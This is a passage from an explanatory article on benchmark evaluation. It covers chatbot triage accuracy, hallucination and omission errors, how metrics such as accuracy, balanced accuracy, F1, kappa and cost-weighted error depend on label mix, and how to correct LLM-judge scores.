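Because the patterns differ, changing the mix of urgency levels moves the two scores in opposite directions. With equal numbers of cases at each level, these recalls give an accuracy of 53% for the psychiatric cases and 63% for ChatGPT Health. With the *AcuityBench* mix, which is half emergencies, they give 66% and 60%. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that adding emergencies makes a test harder. The figures do not show which system is better, because the cases were different.

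Some of the apparent errors may be matters of opinion. When 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric cases, pairs of them agreed only 63% of the time, and less often at the two middle levels. But the chatbots did worst at the second level even on cases where at least three quarters of the clinicians agreed.

The chatbots put the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. This suggests that a simple adjustment to each chatbot's levels could make them more accurate. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a conversion rule for each chatbot and applied the rules to newly written messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots recognised as many emergencies as before. It is unknown whether the rules would also work for new patients.

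Newer versions did not improve evenly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 25 points more accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro but recognised one fewer of the 28 emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was five points less accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 but recognised two more emergencies. A difference of one or two cases could easily be chance, but a model can evidently gain 25 points in overall accuracy without recognising more emergencies.

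### Newer models and high-risk questions

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, is the most recent of these studies. It tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 questions about lungs and breathing, through the websites patients use. The questions were divided equally into low, moderate and high risk, where high risk means the person needs emergency care at once. The models answered in their own words, and two respiratory physicians graded the replies without knowing which model had written them. An acceptable reply had to be accurate and safe, name the essential warning signs and not recommend care too late.

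| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, all questions | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Acceptable, low risk | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| Acceptable, moderate risk | 90% | 84% | 76% |
| Acceptable, high risk | 78% | 68% | 58% |
| Under-triaged, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triaged, high risk | 8% | 16% | 22% |

ChatGPT-5.5 has the highest share of acceptable replies at every level of risk, so it would rank first with any mix of risk levels. But the size of its lead depends on the mix, because it leads Grok by 8 points on low-risk questions and by 20 on high-risk ones.

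Xiao and colleagues filled a quota of questions for each level, and they note that their set does not represent what patients actually ask. If 90% of real questions were low-risk, 8% moderate and 2% high, the three models would score 95%, 91% and 86%. These scores are all higher than in the study, but each model would still fail the same proportion of people in danger.

Part of the decline from low to high risk may come from the grading, since a reply to a dangerous situation has more warning signs to mention. But the models also recommended an acceptable level of care less often when the risk was high. ChatGPT-5.5 did so for 91 of the 100 low- and moderate-risk questions and 42 of the 50 high-risk ones (84%). Grok did so for 82 of the 100 and 31 of the 50 (62%).

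When models chose a level in *AcuityBench*, most did best on emergencies, but these three models all did worst on the high-risk questions. A likely reason is that they wrote free replies, which substantially lowered the urgency in *AcuityBench*, but the cases and the grading also differed. The high-risk rates are also imprecise. ChatGPT-5.5's under-triage rate of 8% is four questions out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 19%.

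## Differences hidden by subject, difficulty and type of error

Triage has four labels, so an evaluator can split a triage score by label. Many benchmarks have no fixed set of labels. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a number that occurs nowhere else in the test, and the letter of a correct multiple-choice option is unrelated to the question's subject. An evaluator can reweight by subject or difficulty instead, if every item belongs to exactly one category. But someone has to choose the categories, and a test's makers may not have recorded any.

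Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, derive the categories from the model's own predictions. They then calculate Harmony, a number between 0 and 1 that should be high if a model does about equally well across a benchmark and low if its results depend on only part of it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Group the questions. The program records the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens as it goes through the correct answer, and averages them. Questions with similar averages go into the same cluster. The program tries between 2 and 20 clusters and keeps the number that separates the questions best.
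2. Measure the model's accuracy aᵢ in each cluster and its overall accuracy μ.
3. Score each cluster's closeness to the overall accuracy as Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²). This is 1 for a cluster exactly at the average and approaches 0 for one far from it. The yardstick b is 1.4826 times the median distance of the cluster accuracies from their own median, with a minimum of two percentage points.
4. Multiply each Kᵢ by the cluster's share of the questions, then rescale the products so that they add up to one. Call the results pᵢ.
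5. Calculate the entropy of these weights, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and divide it by the logarithm of the number of clusters. The result is 1 if all the weights are equal and close to 0 if one cluster has nearly all the weight.

Suppose a biology benchmark has three clusters, with the following invented figures. Overall accuracy is 76.5% and b is 14.8 points.

| Cluster | Share of questions | Accuracy | Closeness Kᵢ | Weight pᵢ |
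|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbiology | 60% | 90% | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Animal biology | 25% | 60% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Plant biology | 15% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Harmony is 0.55. Microbiology has the most questions, so it dominates the weights and pulls the average towards its own score. If each cluster had the same number of questions, the model would score 67%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed Harmony for 36 open-weight models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Harmony tended to vary more between models on benchmarks where its average was low. It rose with model size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fell in Qwen and Llama, so larger models were not reliably more even.

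### What rebalancing changed

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested whether low Harmony makes a score fragile by removing questions that were very similar to others, which usually raised Harmony. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, it shifted substantially, often by more than chance would explain. They had removed more questions, up to half, from the benchmarks with low Harmony, so those scores could change more. But the pattern remained when they removed the same share from every benchmark.

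This is good evidence that PubMedQA scores depend on which questions its makers included, but weaker evidence about the mix of subjects. Unlike reweighting, removing similar questions also changes what each cluster contains, and the cluster accuracies often moved closer to the overall average as a result. Some of the shift on PubMedQA may therefore be a spectrum effect, caused by a change in the kind of question within each cluster.

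The clusters also depend on the model, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend because they are asking whether a score represents a particular model's behaviour. But even within a family, the BoolQ questions that counted as alike varied from model to model, with an average correlation of about 0.33, compared with more than 0.7 for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On a yes-or-no test, a model's prediction mostly reflects how strongly it favours yes or no, so the clusters may partly group questions by the favoured answer instead of by subject. When they repeated the analysis with one fixed set of clusters per benchmark, the new Harmony scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the old ones but differed from them by 0.11 on average.

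A more basic problem with the formula is that Harmony can be higher for a model whose score depends on the mix of questions than for one whose score does not. If a benchmark has two equally large clusters, and a model gets everything right in one and everything wrong in the other, both clusters are 50 points from the average. They therefore get equal weights and Harmony is 1, the highest possible value, although changing the mix could move the model's score anywhere from 0% to 100%. If a model is equally accurate in both clusters but 90% of the questions are in one of them, Harmony is 0.47, although changing the mix would not move the model's score at all.

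An evaluator therefore cannot use Harmony to work out how far a score would move under another mix. Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure the size of the differences between clusters, and they recommend using it alongside a breakdown. The breakdown is more useful because an evaluator can reweight it to any mix.

### Weak groups inside a category

A category's accuracy is an average over its items, so it can hide a group that the model handles poorly, just as the overall score can. Researchers in medical imaging call this hidden stratification. Among the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study, for example, the service missed most of the asthma attacks but none of the strokes. Small groups are especially easy to overlook. If a group makes up 5% of a category, failing every item in it lowers the category's accuracy by at most five percentage points.

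Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that model rankings varied within college physics, a single MMLU subject. Qwen3 14B scored 69.6% overall and Qwen3 4B 58.8%, but the smaller model led by 71.4% to 57.1% on special relativity and by 83.3% to 66.7% on electromagnetism. In college biology, by contrast, the Qwen3 models ranked in nearly the same order in every cluster as they did overall.

Finer categories contain fewer questions, however, so their scores are less reliable. The percentages for special relativity fit a cluster of seven questions, and those for electromagnetism fit a cluster of six. If those are the true sizes, the smaller model leads by only one question in each. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, scored 56.5% on quantum mechanics, while the 1.7B version scored 34.8%. But the 0.6B model's overall score of 24.5% is about what guessing among four options would give, so a preference for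 certain answer letters might explain its quantum mechanics score as well as knowledge of the subject would.

### Steady accuracy, changing answers

A breakdown by category shows how a model does on different items, but not whether it would answer the same item the same way again. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Robustness* by putting about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of benchmark questions. A reliable model should ignore these words because they carried no information. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, spread over ten different texts.

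For each question, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the share of correct answers without the extra text from the share with it. The average of these differences is the change in accuracy. The average of their absolute sizes, which they call instability, keeps gains and losses from canceling out. A third figure is the average loss on the tenth of the questions where accuracy fell most. Repeated answers vary by chance even without the extra text, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that variation and subtracted it from the last two figures. The table shows results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the models' reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

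| Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in accuracy, points | Instability, points | Loss on worst-hit tenth, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

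GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, but on a tenth of the questions its chance of answering correctly fell by about 20 points on average. Gains on other questions made up for the loss. By contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Sorting the questions by subject would probably not have revealed which ones the extra text would affect, because the affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Ambiguous wording did not predict the changes either. The best predictor was how uncertain the model had been about the question without the extra text, but it correlated only modestly (0.21) with the size of the change and almost not at all with its direction. The relevant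 measure is therefore how difficult a question is for a particular model, which an evaluator can find only by asking that model the same question several times.

Random web pages and earlier, unrelated questions affected GPT-5.4 in much the same way as thousands of made-up words. Few users will type such text into a chatbot, but a model working as an agent often reads long files that have little to do with its next step. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the loss on the worst-hit tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4. For GPT-5.4, going from no reasoning to low effort helped a lot, but going from medium to high did not reduce the worst losses further.

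### Consistency on tasks a model has mastered

The problem may shrink as models improve. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from sorting film reviews to GPQA. Each item came in 24 versions, with changes such as a paraphrase, different worked examples or random characters in the prompt. A model counted as consistent on an item only if all 24 of its answers agreed.

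Consistency rose with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variance across models and datasets. On the film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81% to 94% of items. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare that consistency with a baseline of 33% to 54%, which is how often all 24 answers would agree if each were right or wrong independently. They conclude that researchers may not need to work on consistency separately, because it will come with better performance.

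That baseline is easy to beat. A clear-cut review is easy in all 24 versions, so a model's answers to them are not independent, and errors concentrate on the few difficult reviews. The strong overall correlation also comes partly from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. Models with similar accuracy on the same dataset can still differ in consistency. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller on 56%.

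Zhang and colleagues found cases where accuracy and instability rose together. The training that turned the base version of Gemma 4 12B into an assistant raised its accuracy on MMLU from 58.5% to 78.5%, but also raised its loss on the worst-hit tenth from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Part of that increase is expected, because a model that gets more questions right has more correct answers to lose. But GPT-5.5 was equally unstable on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, despite accuracies of 50% and 80%, so accuracy alone does not determine how stable a model is.

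These results are compatible if models answer consistently mainly when their accuracy is very high. A score of 97% on a simple task is reasonable evidence that most answers will stay the same when the wording changes, although at least 6% of the film reviews still got a different answer in one of the 24 versions. A score of 80% is much weaker evidence of this. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested no closed models, so their result may not apply to the systems most people use.

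### Guessing and admitting ignorance

Accuracy also treats all failures alike. When a model lacks a fact, it scores zero whether it declines to answer or makes up an answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, separates the two. It put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models, with instructions that they should answer only if confident and that declining was better than being wrong.

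A second model sorted the answers into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of answers that were not fully correct. The Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Some figures in the table were calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partly correct or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
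|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | about −10 |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 have the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about 600 more wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but has a better index because it so often declined to answer.

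That last comparison depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, which the index sets at one point, the same amount it adds for a right answer. If the penalty were less than about 0.8 points, GPT-5 would score higher than Claude Haiku 4.5. A person might prefer GPT-5 if they can check every answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 if they can't. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 and come fourth.

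Hallucination rates are hard to compare between models because the denominator includes only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and those differ from model to model. A knowledgeable model fails mostly on obscure facts, while a weaker model also fails on easier ones. Over-triage rates in medical research have a similar denominator problem. The hallucination rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and an evaluator also needs the accuracy to know how often that happens.

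Newer models still guess often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. A user who looked only at accuracy would have missed the improvement.

The top model also varied across the benchmark's six domains, which include law, health and software engineering. Models from three companies took first place. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise choosing a model by its results in the relevant domain.

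### Harm from what an answer leaves out

In medical advice, a wrong answer can recommend something harmful or leave out something necessary. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures both. Its benchmark has 100 cases, each with ten variants, based on questions that family doctors and other generalists sent to specialists at Stanford. For every case, three doctors rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or more counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three doctors agreed that it was.

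In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a serious reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended giving the next dose more slowly, with drugs to prevent a reaction, which would risk another serious reaction.

Most of the severe errors were less visible than that. A 2026 revision of the study covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A reviewer who checked only whether each recommendation was sound would miss nearly all of these omissions, because nothing in the text is wrong. Doing nothing at all could have caused severe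 harm in 37% of cases, entirely through omission.

Wu and colleagues combine the errors into one score by counting a moderate error as 8 mild ones and a severe error as 24. They chose these weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. This makes the ranking more stable but gives no medical reason to treat a severe error as exactly three times as bad as a moderate one. Two systems could also reach the same score with different balances of omission and commission, even though a doctor reviewing every recommendation could catch a dangerous drug more easily than a missing test.

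The share of omissions partly reflects how the answers were graded. The doctors' lists describe a comprehensive consultation, including counselling and follow-up, and the grading program often counted an action as missing if the model had only implied it. A prompt asking for a complete plan improved the general-purpose models' scores, so some omissions came from how the models interpreted the task, not from a lack of medical knowledge. The same prompt lowered the clinical tools' scores, probably because their makers had already given them detailed instructions.

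## Which summary measures depend on the label mix

An evaluator who knows a model's recall on every label often needs a single number to rank models or to decide whether a new version should replace an old one. Accuracy is the usual choice. Researchers have devised many alternatives, often because they found accuracy misleading when some labels are rare, but most of these also change with the label mix.

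The table applies eight measures to the invented START model introduced at the beginning, which has recalls of 95% on green, 60% on yellow, 90% on red and 80% on black. The proportions within each row of its confusion matrix are the same for the bus and building cases, and only the label mix differs. The bus cases are 70% green, 15% yellow, 10% red and 5% black, and the building cases are 10% green, 40% yellow, 40% red and 10% black.

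| Measure | Bus in the ditch | Collapsed building |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Lowest per-class recall | 60% | 60% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Youden's J, red against the rest | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Cost of errors per 100 patients | 18.5 | 46.5 |

### Averages of the recalls

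Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the recalls, here (95 + 60 + 90 + 80) / 4 = 81.25%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets it as the probability that the model is right on a case drawn by choosing a label at random and then a random case with that label. Each label is equally likely to be chosen, however many cases it has. Of the common measures Opitz analysed, only balanced accuracy and its close variants never change with the label mix.

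A system can still have a high average recall when its recall on one label is low. Opitz re-examined a 2017 competition in which 37 systems sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral and were ranked by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the recalls on each label. One of the two joint winners scored 68.1%, with recalls of 88%, 51% and 65%. The fifth-placed system scored 66.9%, with more even recalls of 70%, 64% and 67%. It also had the highest accuracy of the top eight.

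Ranking those eight by their lowest recall would put the fifth-placed system first. The lowest recall does not depend on the label mix either, but it ignores every label except one, and if that label is rare, the measure is based on only a few cases. It works better as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank models. The geometric mean of the recalls is a compromise, since it falls when the recalls are uneven. For the START model it is 80.0%, slightly below the plain average.

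### F1 and precision

The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (cases with the label + cases the model gave the label)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of these scores over the labels. The START model makes nearly twice as many mistakes on the building cases as on the bus cases, yet its macro-F1 is higher on the building cases (81.4%, compared with 80.1%). Its recall for each label is the same in both settings, but its precision differs. Yellow patients are more common in the building, so 84% of the model's "yellow" answers are correct there, compared with 67% on the bus. Its precision on red is also higher in the building, and the two gains outweigh a loss on green.

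Researchers often choose macro-F1 because its final average gives every label equal weight, but each label's F1 still depends on how common the other labels are. The name is also used for two different formulas. One averages the labels' F1 scores, and the other averages precision and recall across labels, then takes their harmonic mean. The two results can differ by as much as 50 points. Only ten of the 42 competition reports that Opitz checked gave a formula for their measure. One team had developed its system without knowing that the organisers used the other macro-F1.

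F1 for a single label leaves out correct rejections, the irrelevant items a system correctly ignored. It therefore suits searches for rare items, where the number of correct rejections doesn't matter. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms, in which F1 is 0.90 whether there are no correct rejections or 10,000. In another example, F1 calculated from a single table is 0.73 for one class and 0.98 for the other, so a reported F1 means little to a reader who does not know which class it describes.

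### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (A − e) / (1 − e)

Here A is the accuracy, and e is the agreement expected from a model that assigns tags at random in the same proportions. Most of the bus patients are green and the model mostly answers "green", so e is 51%, compared with 34% in the building. The Matthews correlation coefficient has the same numerator but a different denominator, and with two classes it is the ordinary correlation between true and predicted labels. Both measures are 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for a random one.

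When a condition is rare, the label mix can have a far larger effect than in the table. Baygin and colleagues consider a test with a recall of 80% on people who have a condition and 90% on people who do not. Kappa and the Matthews correlation are both 0.70 if half of the people have the condition, but they fall to 0.01 and 0.07 respectively if one in a thousand has it. Balanced accuracy is 85% in both cases.

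Kappa is most useful for comparing two people's labels when neither set counts as the truth. Even then, it should be reported with the raw agreement, because kappa can be low when agreement is high. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, two pairs of raters each agree on 85 of 100 cases, but kappa is 0.70 for one pair and 0.32 for the other, because most of the second pair's cases have the same label.

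Some researchers recommend the Matthews correlation as a general default because it uses all four cells of a two-class confusion matrix. Opitz notes that an extra error can sometimes raise the score, a drawback the Matthews correlation shares with kappa. Neither measure shows which labels the model confuses. The Matthews correlation is safest for comparing models on one test set, where the label mix is the same for all of them.

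### Youden's J

Youden's J comes from medical testing and applies to two classes. It is sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity and specificity are the recalls for the positive and negative classes. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect test gives 1. Balanced accuracy with two classes is (J + 1) / 2, so both measures always rank models in the same order. J suits a yes-or-no test that people will use in populations with different shares of positives, but it doesn't show which recall is low.

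With more than two labels, J can change with the label mix. In the table, the positive class is red and the negative class is everyone else. Sensitivity is 90% in both settings, but specificity falls from 93% on the bus to 73% in the building. Most of the non-red patients on the bus are green, and the model never tags green patients red. In the building, most of them are yellow, and the model tags 35% of yellow patients red.

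*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) suggests computing J for each label against the rest and averaging the results. It describes this average as linearly related to balanced accuracy, which is true if the labels are equally common. For the START model, the average J falls from 0.78 on the bus to 0.72 in the building, while balanced accuracy stays the same. Balanced accuracy is therefore the better choice for an evaluator with several labels.

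### Weighting errors by their cost

None of the measures so far takes into account that tagging a red patient yellow may do more harm than tagging a yellow patient red. Cost-weighted error does. The evaluator sets a cost for each kind of mistake and calculates the average cost per case. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes it in a form equivalent to

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ πᵢ rᵢⱼ

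where πᵢ is the share of label i, rᵢⱼ is the fraction of cases with true label i that the model labels j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that answer, usually zero if it is correct. The last row of the table charges one point for each over-triaged patient and five for each under-triaged one. Going from the bus to the building, the number of mistakes roughly doubles but their cost rises two and a half times, because the building has more red patients for the model to under-triage.

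A cost of 46.5 points is hard to interpret by itself, so Ferrer divides the cost by that of the best strategy that always gives the same answer. Here, that strategy is to tag everyone red, which costs 90 points on the bus and 60 in the building. The model's normalised cost is therefore 0.21 on the bus and 0.78 in the building. With these costs, using the model in the building saves less than a quarter of the cost of tagging everyone red, which is hard to guess from an accuracy of 77.5%.

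Cost-weighted error changes with the label mix, but the mix appears explicitly in the formula, so an evaluator can set πᵢ to the target mix without changing the test cases. The total doesn't show whether it comes from many small errors or a few grave ones, and someone has to choose the costs. Cost-weighted error is the best summary when the people responsible for a system can agree on rough costs. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends it for all classification tasks and advises against F-scores and the Matthews correlation. Ferrer (2025), in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes*, also argues that it is better than the usual alternatives.

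Optimising a substitute for the real objective can lead to a poor choice of threshold, as an example from Baygin and colleagues shows. They took one set of simulated risk scores, with 10% positive cases, and tried five thresholds above which a case counted as positive. They penalised a missed positive 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The threshold with the best F1 had the highest total penalty of the five, at 473.5 points per 1,000 cases. A threshold chosen to catch at least 95% of positives had a penalty of 274.

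### Equal shares or real shares

The main dispute is between accuracy and balanced accuracy. Ferrer shows that both are special cases of cost-weighted error. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, while balanced accuracy weights a mistake in inverse proportion to how common the true label is. Under balanced accuracy, a mistake about a black-tag patient on the bus counts 14 times as much as one about a green-tag patient, but in the building the two count the same. The harm to a patient does not depend on how many others have the same tag, so these weights have no medical justification.

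Balanced accuracy equals accuracy on a set with equal shares of each label, but hardly any disaster produces as many black-tag patients as green ones. In the earlier example, balanced accuracy favours model Q even for a service whose cases match the first test set, on which P makes fewer mistakes.

The reason to use balanced accuracy is uncertainty about the label mix in use, not a belief that the labels are equally common. Opitz advises comparing the test mix with the mix expected in use, and relying more on measures such as balanced accuracy when the expected mix is uncertain. Balanced accuracy can also be compared across test sets with different mixes, provided that the cases within each label are similar. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing plain accuracy across such sets is generally not meaningful.

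A standard argument against accuracy is less decisive than it looks. Baygin and colleagues describe 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A rule that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate, while a screening model that finds 80 of the 100 cases but raises 495 false alarms is 94.9% accurate. Balanced accuracy ranks the model higher, at 87.5% compared with 50% for the rule.

The model avoids 80 missed cases but raises 495 more false alarms, so it is better only if a missed case is worse than about 6.2 false alarms. Using accuracy gives a missed case the same weight as a false alarm, while using balanced accuracy gives it 99 times the weight. The true ratio may well exceed 6.2 for a serious disease, in which case balanced accuracy ranks the right option higher, but it might not for a mild one.

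Accuracy is therefore the right summary when the test mix matches the mix in use and all errors are equally serious. Flores and colleagues argue that medical evaluations often meet neither condition, since developers deliberately train many medical models on more balanced data than the models will encounter in practice. For systems that give probabilities, they propose averaging the harm from errors over a plausible range of mixes. An emergency service that expects between 2% and 10% of its patients to be black-tag could average over that range instead of assuming a single share, such as 25%. Hand and Christen (2024) argue more generally in *Selecting a classification performance measure* that the measure has to match the purpose of the classification.

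Publishing the recalls lets readers make these choices. Opitz notes that readers can estimate precision in a new setting from the recalls, an expected label mix and how often the model gives each label. They cannot calculate the recalls from the old precisions in the same way, because those precisions depend on the old label mix.

### When a language model marks the answers

Many benchmarks use a language model to judge whether answers are right. Developers usually check the judge by comparing its marks with people's, and the resulting agreement rate is itself an accuracy score with two labels, "right" and "wrong". The judge from Lee and colleagues accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, so it agrees with people 72% of the time if a tenth of the answers are right, 80% if half are, and 88% if nine tenths are. In the last case, a judge that accepted every answer would agree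 with people more often, 90% of the time.

In December 2025, Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, argued that developers should choose judges by Youden's J. Suppose a share x of a model's answers break a safety rule, and the judge flags a share y. If s is the judge's sensitivity and f is the rate at which it flags harmless answers, then

y = s x + f (1 − x) = f + (s − f) x

Since f is one minus the specificity, s − f is J. If two models' true rates differ by Δx, their measured rates will differ by J × Δx on average. A judge with a J of 0.6 turns a true gap of ten points into a measured gap of six.

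In one of their examples, two judges mark 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a rule. The first judge catches 76% of these and clears 85% of the harmless responses, for a J of 0.61. The second catches 57% and clears 92%, for a J of 0.49. The second has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), F1 and macro-F1, but it shrinks the measured differences between models more.

They then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges that ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. The order of the measures is informative, but the percentages may not carry over to real judges, because the simulation drew every sensitivity and false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than guessing.

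J also doesn't account for the noise in a judge's marks. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, one judge catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless responses, so its J is 0.225. The other catches 20% and raises no false alarms, so its J is 0.20. They call the first judge better. But suppose each judge marks 1,000 responses from a model that breaks the rule 20% of the time and 1,000 from one that does so 25% of the time. The first judge would put the models in the right order about 83% of the time and the second about 86%, because false alarms add random variation. J is a good first criterion for choosing a judge, but a judge with a slightly higher J may still rank models less reliably.

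### Correcting the judge's score

If a judge's two recalls are known, simple algebra can remove its bias. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let θ be the share of answers that are truly right and p the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts right answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrong ones at a rate of one minus its specificity:

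p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and therefore

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge above accepts 720 of 1,000 answers. Then θ = (0.72 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 70%, so the raw score of 72% was two points too high. For this judge, the raw score is unbiased when exactly 75% of answers are right, because the wrong answers it accepts then balance the right ones it rejects. Above 75%, the raw score is too low.

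The denominator is Youden's J, so the correction multiplies every error in p by 1/J. Errors in the estimated recalls add to this, and estimating the recalls requires answers that people have marked. Lee and colleagues therefore ask whether people could just mark a sample of the test answers, without using the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can give a more precise result than human marking alone from the same number of human marks, even with unlimited free judgments. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

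Their paper, first posted in November 2025, also explains why this correction stays accurate when the share of right answers changes, while prediction-powered inference, a popular alternative, does not. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the judge's average mark exceeds the human average on a hand-marked sample, then subtracts that excess from the judge's score on the test. If half of the hand-marked answers and 90% of the test answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones will accept 60% of the hand-marked answers and 84% of the test answers. Subtracting the ten-point excess gives 74%, but the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true figure, (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 90%, because it requires only that the judge's recalls stay the same.

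When the label mix has not changed, prediction-powered inference is better than the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that its estimates vary less when the samples are large and come from the same population. An evaluator who can have people mark a random sample of the actual test answers should therefore prefer prediction-powered inference. The Rogan–Gladen correction is for reusing older marks from a set with a different share of right answers.

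### When the correction fails

An evaluator can save on expensive human marking by measuring a judge's recalls once and applying them to every model, but the results can be badly wrong because the recalls can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, using Mistral Large as the judge. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, barely better than guessing.

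| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology | Points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same recalls for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate recalls | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned version | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

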